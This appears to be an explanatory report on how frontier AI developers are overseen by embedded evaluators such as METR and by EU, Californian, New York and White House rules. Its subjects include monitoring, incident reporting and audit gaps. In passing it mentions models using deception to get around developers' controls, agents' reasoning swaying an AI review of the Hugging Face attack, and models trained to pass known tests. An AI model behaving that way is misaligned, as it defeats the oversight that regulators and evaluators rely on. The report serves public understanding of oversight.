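Anthropic sorts the evaluators it works with into three tiers with different rights. METR is in the highest. SecureBio, which reviewed the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report, is in the lowest and needs approval to publish. A company that says it works with independent evaluators could mean the lowest tier, so an outsider should ask who controls publication.

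Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom financial regulators place inside large banks, though it admits that the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't choose or remove its examiner. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* notes that even METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects can't see the METR team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets but leaves fewer people able to check the six evaluators' judgement.

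Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks have whole teams of examiners who follow procedures settled over decades. Six METR evaluators each reading 50 transcripts a day for 220 working days would read 66,000 in a year, about one for every 7,300 that Anthropic searched after its own hacking incidents. AI can help with the reading, though the agents' own reasoning swayed the AI analysis in the Hugging Face review. Krell suggests watching whether the number of evaluators grows as the models improve. Adding evaluators may be difficult, because METR has struggled to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

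A company could host evaluators without becoming any safer. It could overwhelm them with documents, or copy its lawyers into every discussion of an incident to make it legally privileged. It could also launch despite their objections, since nothing in the terms Anthropic has announced lets METR stop a release. METR has proposed some protections against this, including private interviews with staff, prompt publication and disclosure of any limits on access. Outsiders can learn a good deal from whether a company agrees to these protections.

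### What the law requires

Outside reviewers need a company's consent unless the law requires the company to give them access. Five sets of rules and commitments now apply to the leading developers, and some are much more binding than others.

| Rules | Binding? | Who enforces them | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | The Act is binding, and signing the Code is voluntary | European Commission | Can demand that a company restrict or withdraw a model |
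| California's SB 53 | Yes | State attorney general | No approval needed, fines afterwards |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from January 1, 2027 | State attorney general | No approval needed, fines afterwards |
| White House accord | No | Nobody | None |
| Federal framework for testing models | No | Nobody | None |

### The European Code of Practice

The AI Act covers companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU and sets extra safety duties for the most powerful models. The Code of Practice describes one way to meet those duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta has not, so it has to show by other means that it complies. Kodama and Chen (2026) note in *Frontier AI safety regulations* that a company in this position may face more requests for information.

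In the chapter's opening principles, signatories recognise the importance of the precautionary principle, particularly where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment of a risk. They also accept that, when identifying risks, they should consider where research and adoption are heading. This is closer to the Rio wording than to the Wingspread wording. Signatories may go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable, but they set the criteria for that judgement themselves.

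The Code is unusual in addressing culture directly. Kodama and Chen list its requirements for a "healthy risk culture": staff can openly challenge decisions about risk and have channels for raising concerns, and the people who assess risk are independent and have incentives to estimate it correctly. Signatories also commit to "not retaliating in any form" against people who give the authorities well-founded information about systemic risks, and to "annually informing workers" of their whistleblower policy. A regulator can confirm that a company sent the annual notice much more easily than it can confirm that workers would dare to use the policy.

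In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz argues that laws and commitments are hopeless without a strong culture behind them, because determined people can game any rule. He may be right that rules can't create good faith, but they can still make abuses harder and leave a record of them.

Under the Code's incident rules, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights. It has 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and its final report must include an analysis of the root cause.

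For each new model, the Code also requires that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", and it recommends giving them at least 20 working days. A company is exempt if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. If it used that exemption for each of a series of small upgrades, outsiders might never test the accumulated change.

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. The Commission can ask a company to add safeguards, restrict a model's availability or withdraw it, and can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue if it refuses. Anthropic's revenue had reached a rate of $65 billion a year by August, and 3% of that would be nearly $2 billion. None of the American measures gives a regulator comparable power over releases. But companies do not need the Commission's approval before they launch,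 so it will usually act on a model that people are already using. Its powers also apply only to the EU market, and a dangerous model released elsewhere can still do harm in Europe.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 makes some voluntary safety promises legally binding. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million that trains models with very large amounts of computing power must publish a safety framework, and the attorney general can seek a fine if the developer "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The developer must also send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months. It must let safety staff report dangers anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates on what it is doing about them.

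The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about eight minutes of revenue at Anthropic's August rate. The publicity from a lawsuit would probably hurt more. The SaferAI researchers also note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

By making promises binding, the law also gives companies a reason to promise less. In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticises Anthropic for being the first company to write a separate and weaker "frontier compliance framework", which he says has no binding provisions on internal deployment. The weaker document shows how a company can reduce its legal exposure without breaking any rule, but it doesn't show that Anthropic became less careful, because the company kept its main policy as well. An outsider should check which of a company's documents the attorney general could enforce.

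Developers must tell California's emergency services office about a critical safety incident within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The duty covers only a narrow set of events, such as deaths or injuries caused by losing control of a model, or a model using deception to get around its developer's controls. It doesn't cover behaviour in tests designed to provoke deception. Most near misses therefore go unreported, and it was unclear whether state law covered the attack on Hugging Face.

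The 15 days also start only when the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack a day after discovering it, which would have met any of the deadlines, but by then Hugging Face had gone more than a week without an explanation. A company that monitors its models poorly gets more time to report, and one that never finds the incident has nothing to report. A reporting requirement therefore works much better when developers are also required to monitor for incidents.

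According to Kodama and Chen, New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law but requires more detailed frameworks and gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report. The shorter deadline would let other developers check their own systems sooner, but first reports will more often be wrong, as the early accounts of the Hugging Face attack were.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that, under the accord, companies should monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and give a committee of independent directors oversight of the results.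 Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

The accord may still change what companies do. Anthropic cited it when it announced METR's access, and a company that refused any outside evaluator would now have to explain why. Zuckerberg called it a starting point for industry-wide standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

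The AI accord signed by Trump and industry leaders leaves companies plenty of room in how they are audited. In the text quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the outside auditor assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. If a company designs a monitor to catch half of dangerous actions and it does, the auditor can approve it. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord also names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to set standards, which could close this gap.

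The federal government has a separate, voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release, under an executive order of June 2. In August, the White House would not disclose what the framework contained or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). It had no plans to publish the details later either, according to Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). It is reasonable to keep particular tests secret, because a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn from them. But if outsiders don't know the standard, they can learn almost nothing about a company's caution from its statement that it took part.

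Congress could replace much of the states' oversight of AI developers. Amodei's public outline would let the government block unsafe models, but Calvin argues that a draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the executive branch to block a release. Mowshowitz did not think the draft was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have displaced so much state law. Amodei replied to Calvin publicly and at length, citing costly decisions such as delaying Mythos and Anthropic's support for SB 53.
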